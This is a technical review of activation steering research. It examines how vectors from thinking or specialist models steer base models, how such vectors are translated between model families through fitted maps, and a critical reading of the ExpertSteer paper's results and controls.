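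The researchers first sort the thinking model's reasoning into classes. They split its written solutions into sentences, average the activations over each sentence, and train a small sparse autoencoder with 5 to 50 features on these averages. Each feature becomes a class of reasoning step, such as stating a known equation or carrying out arithmetic. A language model names the classes, but the method doesn't depend on the names.

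Next they train one vector for each class. The base model reads solutions that the thinking model wrote, and the researchers mark every token where the base model would have chosen a different one. The thinking model's activation assigns each of these disagreements to a class. Gradient descent then adjusts the vectors so that the steered base model predicts the thinking model's token. At position $p$, with activation $h_p$ and class $c$, the push is

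$$\alpha(h_p, c)\, V_c,$$

where $V_c$ is the vector for the class and a small neural network calculates the strength $\alpha$. For a model with 4,096 numbers per token, this network has about two million weights, while 15 vectors hold about 61,000 numbers. The direction is fixed for each class, but the strength adapts to the text.

Finally, the base model answers new questions while the thinking model runs alongside it. Where the two predict different next tokens, the classifier picks a class and the researchers add that class's vector. The base model still writes every token itself. In one example from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the task was to find the largest possible value of $|a| + |b| + |c|$ under a constraint on $ax^2 + bx + c$. The steered model first got 1, wrote that this looked too low, tried $a = 8$, $b = -8$, $c = 1$, and reached the correct answer of 17, whereas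 the base model got the problem wrong without steering.

The revised version covers nine pairs of models. In four, the thinking model is an Open-Reasoner-Zero model, trained from a Qwen2.5 base model by reinforcement learning. In another four, it is a distilled model, trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger thinking model. In the ninth, it is QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. Steering recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and about 11% for distilled models.

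The elicitation limit predicts a contrast of this kind. A model trained by reinforcement learning develops its reasoning from its own attempts, so the base model may already have most of the necessary skills. A distilled model was trained on a stronger model's solutions, which could have taught it methods and facts that its base model lacked. If vectors only activate what is already there, they should reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning but miss most of the gains from distillation. The opposite result would be more encouraging for transferring a stronger model's knowledge through a vector, because the distilled pairs are where the stronger model could have added the most new knowledge.

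Venhoff and colleagues caution that the vectors for the distilled pairs may have been badly optimised, and their usage statistics give this some support. With the 14B distilled model, 82% of the steering on MATH500 came from one class, restating the problem, and another 17% came from remarks the model makes about its own thinking. Vectors for those two classes are unlikely to help much with algebra. The training texts also stopped at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off the later, more useful steps of longer solutions.

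### What changed between the two versions

The October 2025 version reported recovering up to 91% of the gap, a figure from one pair on one benchmark. Its MATH500 results, in per cent, were as follows.

| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Steered | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill 1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill 8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5% |
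| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill 14B | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill 32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% |

Steering helped the two largest base models much more than the two smallest. That fits the capacity limit, since a larger base model has more skills to activate. But one of the small models is also the only Llama, so model family may explain part of the difference. The same Qwen2.5-32B model scores 59.4% in one row and 63.4% in another, so differences of a few points mean little.

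The four distilled pairs in this table average 34%, three times the revised figure of 11%. In the first version, the researchers tried several strengths at each steered position and kept the token to which the thinking model gave the highest probability, so the thinking model also influenced the choice of words. They also prompted the base model to reason step by step, while the revised version uses only a plain question-and-answer format. These changes may explain part of the drop.

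For the last pair in the table, the first version includes three controls. All three kept a general vector, trained on whole solutions, that captures habits such as writing in the first person.

| Condition | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector with random vectors in place of the trained ones | 77.2% |
| General vector with trained vectors for randomly chosen classes | 77.8% |
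| Full method | 84.4% |

The full method beat the random vectors by about seven points, so the trained directions and their timing both mattered. But in the paper's best result, the general vector alone produced 13.4 of the 21 points gained. That vector pushes the model towards writing like a thinking model, without any choice of reasoning step.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors hold too little information to encode the answers to hundreds of problems, so the ability must be in the base model. The vectors do hold too little, but the thinking model's choices also convey information. Each choice among 15 classes can convey up to 3.9 bits. Steering 12% of the tokens in a 1,000-token solution could therefore convey up to 470 bits for a single problem, while most final answers would need fewer than 20. Much of this capacity probably goes unused, because a class such as "arithmetic"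 doesn't specify which numbers to add. Still, the thinking model processes each problem and guides the solution throughout, so the results can't show that the base model could have done the same with fixed vectors.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The contrast between the two kinds of thinking model supports elicitation only if reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that the base model already has. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Some point out that a base model given enough attempts at each problem often catches up with its trained counterpart, which suggests that training made existing solutions more likely. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that training improves simple steps until the model can combine them into chains of reasoning that the base model did not produce.

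Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested several explanations on one pair of models. On 120 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.0% in a single attempt, and a version they had trained by reinforcement learning solved 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

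The first word of the solutions accounted for much of the gain. The trained model began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain. The word "To" had accounted for a similar share in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A fixed vector can easily make a change this simple.

The later tokens contributed more, and Zhang and colleagues found no simple substitute for them. Inserting the word "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit. When they kept the opening but used the base model's own most probable token at each disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. The base model could continue from the trained model's tokens but would not have chosen them by default. Fixed vectors may be able to change such choices too, since they recovered nearly all of the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

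With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed method solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. So a base model with occasional guidance can reach solutions that the trained model rarely finds. But the guidance was specific to each problem, and the method had to run both models at every token.

The two sides may partly be describing the same change. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, so it solves the whole problem in about 0.1% of attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, that becomes 35%. The trained model's ability would look new if the base model were given 16 attempts, because it would almost certainly fail them all, but latent if it were given 256, because it would then have about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. A steering vector that made each step more reliable could produce an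 equally large gain on long problems without teaching the model any new step.

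## How a direction is translated from one model to another

Sinii and colleagues could swap vectors between versions of Qwen2.5 because they share an architecture and most of their training. Translating a vector between unrelated models first requires building an alignment map, and how the map is built limits what the translated vector can contain.

### Why a copied vector fails

Unrelated models can differ in depth as well as width. Google's Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has 32, so layer 14 in one does not correspond to layer 14 in the other.

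Models with activations of equal width still use different coordinates. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for six emotions in models that process images as well as text. The vectors for the same emotion in Ministral-3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B had a cosine similarity near zero, as unrelated directions would. Adding Ministral's unmodified vectors to Qwen's activations had essentially no emotion-specific effect.

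Models also differ in the scale of their activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured how much each number in an activation varies among texts of the same class. The average variance was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so a typical number varies by about 0.1 in Llama and by 60 to 80 in Gemma. A steering vector large enough to disrupt Llama could therefore be too small to matter in Gemma.

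### Fitting a map on shared text

The usual remedy is to run the same texts through both models and fit a map between the two sets of activations. Let row $i$ of $X_S$ be the source's activation for text $i$, and row $i$ of $X_T$ the target's. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, use ordinary least squares, which finds the matrix $W$ that brings $X_S W$ as close as possible to $X_T$:

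$$W = \arg\min_{W'} \lVert X_S W' - X_T \rVert^2 = X_S^{+} X_T.$$

Here $X_S^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $X_S$, which is used in place of an inverse when a matrix doesn't have one. A steering vector $v$ from the source model becomes $vW$ in the target model.

Suppose both models have two numbers per token, and the fitting corpus consists of one happy text and one sad text.

| Text | Source activation | Target activation |
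|---|---|---|
| Happy | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Sad | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |

The map that fits these is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns every vector by 90 degrees and doubles its length. The source's vector towards happiness is the happy activation minus the sad one, $(1, -1)$. Its translation is $(1, -1)W = (2, 2)$. The original vector is perpendicular to this, so copying it would have pushed the target in a direction that has nothing to do with happiness.

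With thousands of dimensions, plain least squares can fit accidents of the particular texts. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use ridge regression, which penalises large entries in the map, and they include an offset $b$. With $X_S$ and $X_T$ centred on their averages, the map is

$$h_T \approx h_S W + b, \qquad W = \big(X_S^\top X_S + \lambda I\big)^{-1} X_S^\top X_T,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means a stronger penalty. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels when they translate it: $(h_S + v)W + b - (h_S W + b) = vW$.

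Probes are translated differently from steering vectors. To use the source model's probe on the target model, one maps the target's activation back into the source's activation space and applies the probe there. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, translated probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes, while translated steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own vectors. A translated probe that performs well is therefore weak evidence that the matching vector will steer the target.

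The texts used to fit the map also matter. Huang and colleagues fit some maps on the same texts that define the concept and others on unrelated texts. *PRISM* (2026), which moves directions from a smaller model to a larger model in the same family, fits its map only on benign inputs. Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia. Their maps explained 48–70% of the variance in the target model's activations on new neutral texts, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment that the researchers wanted to use for steering.

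### Rotations and low-rank maps

An orthogonal map, also called a Procrustes map, may rotate or reflect the source's space but not stretch it. All lengths and angles survive the translation. Xing and colleagues fit it by solving

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert X_S R - X_T \rVert.$$

Singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors a matrix into directions ranked by how much they contribute, gives the solution. If $X_S^\top X_T = U\Sigma V^\top$, then $R = UV^\top$. In the two-dimensional example, $R$ makes the 90-degree turn without the doubling, so $(1, -1)$ becomes $(1, 1)$.

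Xing and colleagues fitted a rotation from Ministral to Qwen on 3,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The rotation raised the average cosine between matching emotion vectors from near zero to 0.47, and to 0.70 when they fitted it on neutral faces instead. Ministral's rotated vectors also steered Qwen, raising the log-probability of the intended emotion by 3.33 with the photograph rotation and 4.11 with the face rotation. Qwen's own vectors raised it by 4.96.

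Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, restrict the map in another way. Their method, UNLOCK, typically has far fewer texts than there are numbers in an activation, so it aligns only the main directions of variation. The first step is an SVD of each model's activations:

$$X_S = U_S \Sigma_S V_S^\top, \qquad X_T = U_T \Sigma_T V_T^\top.$$

They keep the top $k$ columns of $V_S$ and $V_T$, written $V_S^k$ and $V_T^k$, and describe each activation by its $k$ coordinates along them. A small least-squares map then links the two sets of coordinates:

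$$\hat X_S = X_S V_S^k, \qquad \hat X_T = X_T V_T^k, \qquad W^{*} = \hat X_S^{+} \hat X_T.$$

To translate a vector, they project it onto the source's $k$ directions, apply $W^{*}$, and rebuild a full-length vector from the target's $k$ directions:

$$v_T = v\, V_S^k\, W^{*}\, (V_T^k)^\top.$$

The map's error grew beyond a rank of about 128, which Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute to overfitting. High ranks also had side effects, such as step-by-step reasoning in Chinese when the question was in English. Very low ranks sometimes produced fragmented reasoning. The best rank varied from 1 to 1,024 across 24 combinations of models and benchmarks, and it was 16 or less in ten of them.

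### Maps through word embeddings, and round trips

A map between two models can be fitted to their weights, without running text through them. Every language model stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, which it uses to turn the final activation into a score for that token. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, take these output vectors for 100,000 tokens from two models that share a vocabulary. They fit a least-squares map from one model's vectors to the other's, then apply it to steering vectors in the middle layers.

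This relies on two assumptions. One is that the models arrange their tokens similarly. Lee and colleagues tested it by computing the similarity of every pair among 20,000 tokens in each model and correlating these similarities between models. Correlations were high within the GPT-2 family and for Llama 3's output vectors, but low within Gemma 2 and for the input vectors of the larger Llama 3 models, which store input and output vectors separately.

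The other assumption is that a map fitted at the output still holds in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues found that the alignment seemed to persist through the hidden layers well enough for translated vectors to steer the receiving model. But Billa found that answers become readable through the output step only in the last part of a network, which is a reason to check the map at each layer.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, leave the steering vector in the space it came from and bring the activations to it. If $A$ maps the activations of the model being steered into the other model's space, and $B$ maps them back, the procedure is to translate the activation, steer it there, and bring only the change home:

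$$h' = h + B\big(A(h) + \alpha v\big) - B\big(A(h)\big).$$

When $B$ is linear, the two terms in $A(h)$ cancel and leave $h + \alpha\, vB$, which adds an ordinary translated vector to $h$. Sudakov and colleagues' maps include a small non-linear network, so the change can depend on the activation. The limits on a fixed vector therefore no longer strictly apply.

### Which layer goes with which

Most methods pair layers by relative depth. For layer $\ell_T$ of a target with $L_T$ layers, UNLOCK uses the source layer

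$$\ell_S = \Big\lfloor \frac{L_S}{L_T}\,\ell_T \Big\rfloor,$$

with a minimum of 1. Layer 21 of Gemma 3 12B then goes with layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, and Sadeghi and Becker use exactly this pair. "Terminal" pairing counts back from the last layer instead.

Other methods identify which layers resemble each other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) checks whether texts with similar activations in one layer also have similar activations in another, and it works even if the layers have different widths. Optimal transport matches all the layers of one model to those of the other so that the total difference between matched layers is as small as possible.

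MATCHA, a method from Sudakov and colleagues, learns the layer pairing together with the map. It predicts each target layer from a weighted mixture of all the source layers, with weights that depend on the input. Over 42 pairs of models, deeper target layers generally drew on deeper source layers, but each used a band of neighbouring layers rather than a single one. For models of comparable size, a nearest-neighbour retrieval score rose from 0.73 when layers were paired by relative depth to 0.83 with the learned mixture, so one-to-one pairing was only moderately worse.

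Wang and colleagues choose layers on the opposite principle. They estimate how much each specialist layer reveals about each target layer (their mutual information) and steer at the pairs with the *lowest* values. They reason that the target is most likely to lack the specialist's knowledge there. But low mutual information could equally mean that the two layers have different functions, so a direction from one may have no counterpart in the other.

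### Why such maps might exist

Nothing guarantees that a good linear map exists between two models. The usual reason to expect one is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even if their architectures and training data differ.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, work out what this would imply for models with the same tokenizer and training data. Suppose there is one large universal space of features, and each model keeps a compressed version of it. Writing activations as columns, with $P_S$ and $P_T$ for the two compressions, they derive

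$$h_T = A\,h_S + p, \qquad A = P_T^\top \big(P_S^\top\big)^{+}.$$

The factor on the right maps the source model's activation into the universal space, and $P_T^\top$ maps the result into the target model's space. The vector $p$ is a constant offset.

The derivation assumes that both models use the same features, with the same strength, for every text. A specialist that had learned features the target lacks would violate this assumption. Translation also loses any feature that $P_T$ discards, so the theory that best justifies translation also implies that translation removes whatever the target does not represent.

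There is a fair amount of evidence that different models share some structure. Bello and colleagues compared the features that sparse autoencoders found in two sizes of Gemma, and a linear map fitted them better than it fitted random matrices. Xing and colleagues found that the relations among six emotions were nearly the same in three architectures, with a median CKA of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that even language and vision models approximately match after a rotation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but notes that there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

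The main technical challenge to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which argues for a more modest "Aristotelian" view. Similarity scores can rise with model size for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned. One correction is to shuffle which text goes with which activation and measure the similarity that remains by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction largely removes the growth with size in similarity, as measured by CKA and by Procrustes distance (the error that an orthogonal map minimises). Agreement about neighbours, meaning which texts lie closest to a given text, still grows with size.

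Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the dispute to the use of different criteria. They say the hypothesis claims a very strict kind of agreement, but its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, which is a loose kind. Two models could agree on every text's neighbours and still have no good linear map between them.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. Untrained models had a higher CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity comes from the architecture alone. Convergence was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches an answer, and was strongest on hard problems where reasoning failed. If that holds generally, maps should work better for directions about what a text contains than for directions about how to solve a problem.

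Steering needs models to be similar enough in the direction being translated, but it doesn't need them to grow more similar with size. Sadeghi and Becker's result of 13–47% on concept texts is a more useful guide to that similarity than any trend with size, and it suggests that linear maps between model families are usable but lose a lot.

### What a translated vector can contain

Sadeghi and Becker point out that a translated direction can work only as far as both models encode the concept along directions that the map matches up. The formulas imply a stricter condition. The rest of this section is an inference from those formulas, not a published finding.

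With the least-squares map, the translated vector is

$$vW = v X_S^{+} X_T = c\,X_T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, x_i^{T}, \qquad c = v X_S^{+},$$

where $x_i^{T}$ is the target's own activation for text $i$. So $vW$ is a weighted sum of activations that the target produced by itself. The source determines the weights $c_i$, but every direction in the sum comes from the target. A ridge penalty changes the weights and nothing else, and with centred data the sum runs over the target's deviations from its average. A map fitted this way can only point where the target's states already vary. In effect, it rewrites the outside vector in the target's vocabulary.

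In one common case, the translated vector doesn't depend on the source model. Suppose a researcher fits the map on the same texts that define the steering vector, and there are fewer texts than numbers in an activation. If the source's activations are linearly independent, the weights $c_i$ are those of the difference in means: $+1/n^{+}$ for each of the $n^{+}$ texts with the trait, and $-1/n^{-}$ for each of the $n^{-}$ texts without it. The translated vector is then the target's own difference-in-means vector, as in the two-dimensional example, where $(2, 2)$ is also the target's happy activation $(0, 2)$ minus its sad activation $(-2, 0)$.

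Huang and colleagues probably come close to this case in their main experiments, because they fit the map on each concept's contrasting texts. For one concept, Llama 2's own vector raised the probability of the matching answers from 30.1% to 75.2%, and vectors translated from two other models raised it to 73.1% and 75.0%. The algebra alone would produce such close agreement, so it is not strong evidence of universal concepts. The maps they fitted on a different concept's texts are a better test.

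A low-rank map is stricter still, because the translated vector must lie within the target's top $k$ directions. With $k = 1$, the only direction available is the one along which the target's activations are largest. UNLOCK rescales every translated vector to a fixed length, so the source can then determine only the vector's sign at each layer. Rank 1 was the best setting in three of the 24 combinations. In one of them, Gemma 2 9B went from 21.0% to 74.3% on a set of arithmetic word problems with a vector nominally from the 2B model, using a map fitted on four questions. Whatever caused that gain, hardly any of it can be due to information from the smaller model.

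The restriction is weak when there are many varied texts, because a weighted sum of the target's activations can point in any direction if those activations span its whole space. Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 texts, about three times the number of dimensions in their models, and Lee and colleagues used 100,000 tokens. Even if the activations don't span the space, a weighted sum of them may be a combination that no prompt would produce, such as the eloquent mathematics that Turner and colleagues imagined. A rotation can produce vectors outside the span of the target's activations, but the data don't determine what it does to directions that the fitting texts don't use.

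But more texts don't help with a distinction that the target model never makes. In the example of the two diseases, suppose the medical model's first number represents medicine in general and its second represents which enzyme is missing. The small model represents both texts as medical but computes nothing about the enzyme.

| Text | Medical model (source) | Small model (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaucher disease | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
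| Fabry disease | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

Least squares gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector for medicine plus the right enzyme, $(1, 1)$, becomes $(2, 0)$, which is medicine alone. The vector for the enzyme alone, $(0, 1)$, becomes $(0, 0)$. A million more texts would not change these results as long as the second number predicted nothing in the target.

With real data, the result would be a very short vector made mostly of estimation noise. Sadeghi and Becker, *PRISM* and UNLOCK all rescale vectors after translating them, which would amplify that noise to full strength. A vector's length before rescaling is therefore worth reporting, because a sharp drop suggests that the target model has no counterpart for the original direction.

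### A map that never sees the target

Wang and colleagues' map avoids this restriction, but for a worrying reason. They train an autoencoder on the specialist's activations alone. An encoder $f$ converts each activation $h$ to the target's width, a decoder $g$ converts it back, and training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - g(f(h)) \rVert^2.$$

The target's activations play no part in this. They enter only later, in the choice of layers.

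The objective trains the encoder to preserve information about the specialist, but not to put it where the target represents the same information. If we rotated the encoder's output by 90 degrees and had the decoder undo the rotation first, the reconstruction error would be the same, but every steering vector would point in a different direction in the target. Training could produce any of these equally good encoders, depending on its random starting point, so the specialist's direction for medicine would match the target's direction for medicine only by luck.

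Wang and colleagues apply the whole encoder, including its offset, to the steering vector. As their formula is written, the offset does not cancel, so the target model receives the same extra shift whatever the vector represents.

When the two models have equal widths, Wang and colleagues skip the encoder and copy the vector unchanged. In their main experiments, this happens only within a family, for example from a medical version of Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 or from Qwen2.5-Math to Qwen2.5. Models this closely related may share enough of their coordinates for copying to work. There is no such reason to expect a copied vector to keep its meaning between families.

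## ExpertSteer: steering general models with specialist and larger models

When Wang and colleagues tested ExpertSteer on three target models and 15 benchmarks, all 45 scores went up. This may be surprising, because the method's map does not depend on the target model. They attribute the gains to the experts' knowledge, but their control experiments and many of the individual scores fit other explanations better.

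### The four steps

Suppose the expert is Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a medical version of Llama 3, and the target is Qwen2.5 7B.

1. For each layer of the expert, train a linear autoencoder on 2,000 medical examples. Its encoder turns the expert's 4,096 numbers per token into 3,584, to match Qwen.
2. Using 500 medical examples, estimate the mutual information between each expert layer and each target layer. Keep the pairs with the lowest values.
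3. In each chosen expert layer, train a classifier to tell 2,000 medical examples from 2,000 general ones, and take the direction to which its output is most sensitive.
4. Pass that direction through the encoder and add it to the target's activations at the paired layer.

If $v_i$ is the direction from expert layer $i$, $f_i$ the encoder and $\varepsilon$ the strength, the activation at target layer $j$ becomes

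$$h_j' = h_j + \varepsilon f_i(v_i).$$

Wang and colleagues tried all 90 combinations of one to ten layer pairs and nine strengths from 1 to 16, and kept the one that did best on a small development set. Training took about 17 minutes, and the steered model runs at almost its normal speed.

The training data constrains the autoencoder very little. A linear encoder can preserve 2,000 activations perfectly if its output has at least 2,000 numbers, and all three targets are wider than that. If each example supplies one activation, the trained encoder maps directions outside the span of those activations roughly as it did at its random initialization.

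The mutual information estimate is also doubtful. According to the formula, the researchers compute a value for each example and average the results. But each example supplies only one activation from each model, so the calculation presumably pairs their entries as data points, the first with the first and so on. Since the coordinates of the encoder's output are arbitrary, a low value may only mean that the coordinates don't match.

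### Recursive Feature Machines

The classifier in the third step is a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which comes from research on how neural networks learn which features of their input matter. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) found that the features a trained layer picks out closely match its average gradient outer product, a matrix that records how strongly the network's output responds to changes in each direction. Any predictor has such a matrix, including a kernel machine, which predicts by comparing a new input with its training examples. An RFM computes the kernel machine's matrix, uses it to improve the comparison, and repeats both steps.

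Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used RFMs to steer language models. They measure the similarity of two activations $x$ and $z$ with a Laplace kernel,

$$K_M(x,z) = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M (x-z)}\Big),$$

where $L$ is a constant and $M$ starts as the identity matrix, so that the first round uses ordinary distance. Kernel regression fits a predictor $\hat f$ to the labels, such as 1 for medical and 0 for everything else. The gradients of $\hat f$ at the $n$ training examples then give a new matrix:

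$$M_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \hat f(x_i)\, \nabla \hat f(x_i)^\top.$$

After several rounds, the steering vector is the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction in which the predictor's output changes most.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the gradients at two training examples are $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$. The new matrix is

$$M_{\text{new}} = \frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix}4 & 2\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}4 & -2\\ -2 & 1\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

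In the next round, a difference in the first number counts twice as much as an equal difference in the second. The top eigenvector is $(1, 0)$.

But $(-1, 0)$ is an equally valid eigenvector, and reversing every gradient would produce the same matrix, so the matrix determines a line but doesn't determine which end is medical. Someone has to choose the sign, perhaps by checking which end is nearer to the medical examples. Wang and colleagues give no rule for choosing it, though their code may contain one, and they tried only positive strengths. The sign matters because they swapped the labels for the general-purpose expert, using general examples as positives and specialist ones as negatives. Without a rule for the sign, steering towards medicine and steering away from it could use the same vector.

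It is also unclear which kernel ExpertSteer used, because the paper describes it as Laplacian but gives a formula with no square root, which makes it Gaussian. Llama 3.1 8B's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 45.60 to 53.59 with the Laplacian kernel but only to 46.98 with the Gaussian one. Both vectors came from the same expert, so the 6.6-point gap must come from how the method extracts a direction.

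There may also be too few examples. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a simpler, linear kind of RFM, the error in the matrix shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of samples. With 4,096 dimensions and 4,000 examples, this square root is about 1, and halving it would take about 16,000 examples. The theorem assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions, which activations don't, so it is only a rough guide. It would still be worth checking whether a fresh sample of texts gives the same vector.

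### A classifier of topics

Beaglehole and colleagues took their vectors from the model they were steering, and presented their results as evidence that models contain more knowledge than their answers show. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B what Newton was known for, it described Isaac Newton. With a vector towards Cam Newton, an American football player, it described Cam's career instead. With the opposite vector, it answered a question about Cam Newton's accomplishments by crediting him with the *Principia Mathematica*. Llama already had information about both men, and the vector determined which information it used, even when that made the answer false.

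The labels in ExpertSteer likewise mark a topic. A medical example with a wrong answer would get the same label as one with a right answer, so the classifier isn't trained to find a direction towards correctness. Suppose the first number in an activation represents how medical a text is and the second how accurate it is. If medical and general texts are equally accurate on average, the classifier will find $(1, 0)$, and adding this vector to an activation makes the text more medical but no more accurate.

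The medical and general examples may also differ in more than topic. The medical ones come from UltraMedical, a biomedical training set, and the general ones come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A classifier could separate the two sets partly by style, and steering towards carefully written questions and answers might help on any exam.

A direction that detects a property well may still steer poorly. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that telling English from Chinese is trivial, and that there was no prior reason to expect the same direction to make a model translate. It did, and they call the connection between detection and steering a fundamental open question. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between a probe's direction and the difference in means. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best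 direction for detection was.

### Results beside fine-tuning and distillation

The three targets were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2 2B. Wang and colleagues paired them with a specialist for each of three fields: the medical Llama, a finance version of Llama 3 8B, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For six general benchmarks, the expert was Qwen2.5-14B, which is larger than the targets but not specialised.

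For comparison, they fine-tuned all the weights of each target on training data from the field, and separately distilled the expert into the target. Each figure below is an average over three benchmarks.

| Target and field | Unsteered | ExpertSteer | Fine-tuned | Distilled | Expert itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 52.00 | 56.98 | 56.44 | 56.06 | 76.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, financial | 45.98 | 51.49 | 55.73 | 56.16 | 60.01 |
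| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 51.43 | 54.92 | 46.17 | 44.91 | 58.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 49.65 | 54.03 | 55.55 | 53.20 | 76.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, financial | 65.53 | 70.87 | 67.73 | 66.44 | 60.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 55.05 | 57.26 | 53.48 | 56.88 | 58.55 |
| Gemma-2 2B, medical | 31.17 | 32.21 | 40.60 | 39.79 | 76.61 |
| Gemma-2 2B, financial | 37.15 | 39.47 | 48.76 | 46.54 | 60.01 |
| Gemma-2 2B, maths | 37.94 | 39.28 | 35.11 | 33.99 | 58.55 |

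Steering beat fine-tuning in five of the nine rows. Three of those five are in maths, where fine-tuning made every target model worse, so the training data or settings were probably unsuitable. In medicine and finance, fine-tuning beat steering in four of the six rows.

On the medical tests, steering recovered 20% of the gap to the expert for Llama, 16% for Qwen and 2% for Gemma. Fine-tuning recovered between 18% and 22% for all three, so Gemma could evidently improve on these tests, but the vectors helped it little. Wang and colleagues suggest, based on Llama models of three sizes, that small models benefit most from outside knowledge. Gemma fits this poorly, since it was the smallest of the three main targets and had the smallest gain in every field.

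One possible reason is that a strength of 16 may be too weak to have much effect if Gemma-2's activation values vary as widely as Gemma 3's.

With the general-purpose expert, average scores on four tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 64.68 to 68.45 for Llama, from 72.51 to 77.53 for Qwen and from 46.67 to 48.35 for Gemma. The other two general benchmarks measured safety, and the outside expert gave no clear advantage on them. Wang and colleagues compared ExpertSteer with three methods that take their vectors from the target model, including inference-time intervention and contrastive activation addition. On Qwen all three did better, averaging 80.20 to 82.40 against 79.20 for ExpertSteer. On Llama the best of them scored 72.60 and ExpertSteer 72.80. Refusing a harmful request depends mostly on the model's disposition, so a self-derived vector should be enough.

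### Swapping the source of the vector

The paper's most useful control uses the same method but changes which model supplies the vector. The table shows scores on MMLU's six medical subjects, with the target models across the top.

| Source of the vector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.99 | 61.50 | 31.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.98 | 62.19 | 31.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.71 | 62.22 | 31.82 |
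| Gemma-2 2B | 65.30 | 61.57 | 31.79 |
| Medical expert | 66.71 | 67.53 | 33.87 |

Llama scored 62.98 with its own vector and 66.71 with the expert's (the paper's text gives 66.23 at one point). Wang and colleagues conclude from this that a model is limited by its own knowledge and that an expert supplies better vectors. Their best evidence is the Qwen column, where the expert's vector raised the score by about six points and no other vector raised it by as much as one.

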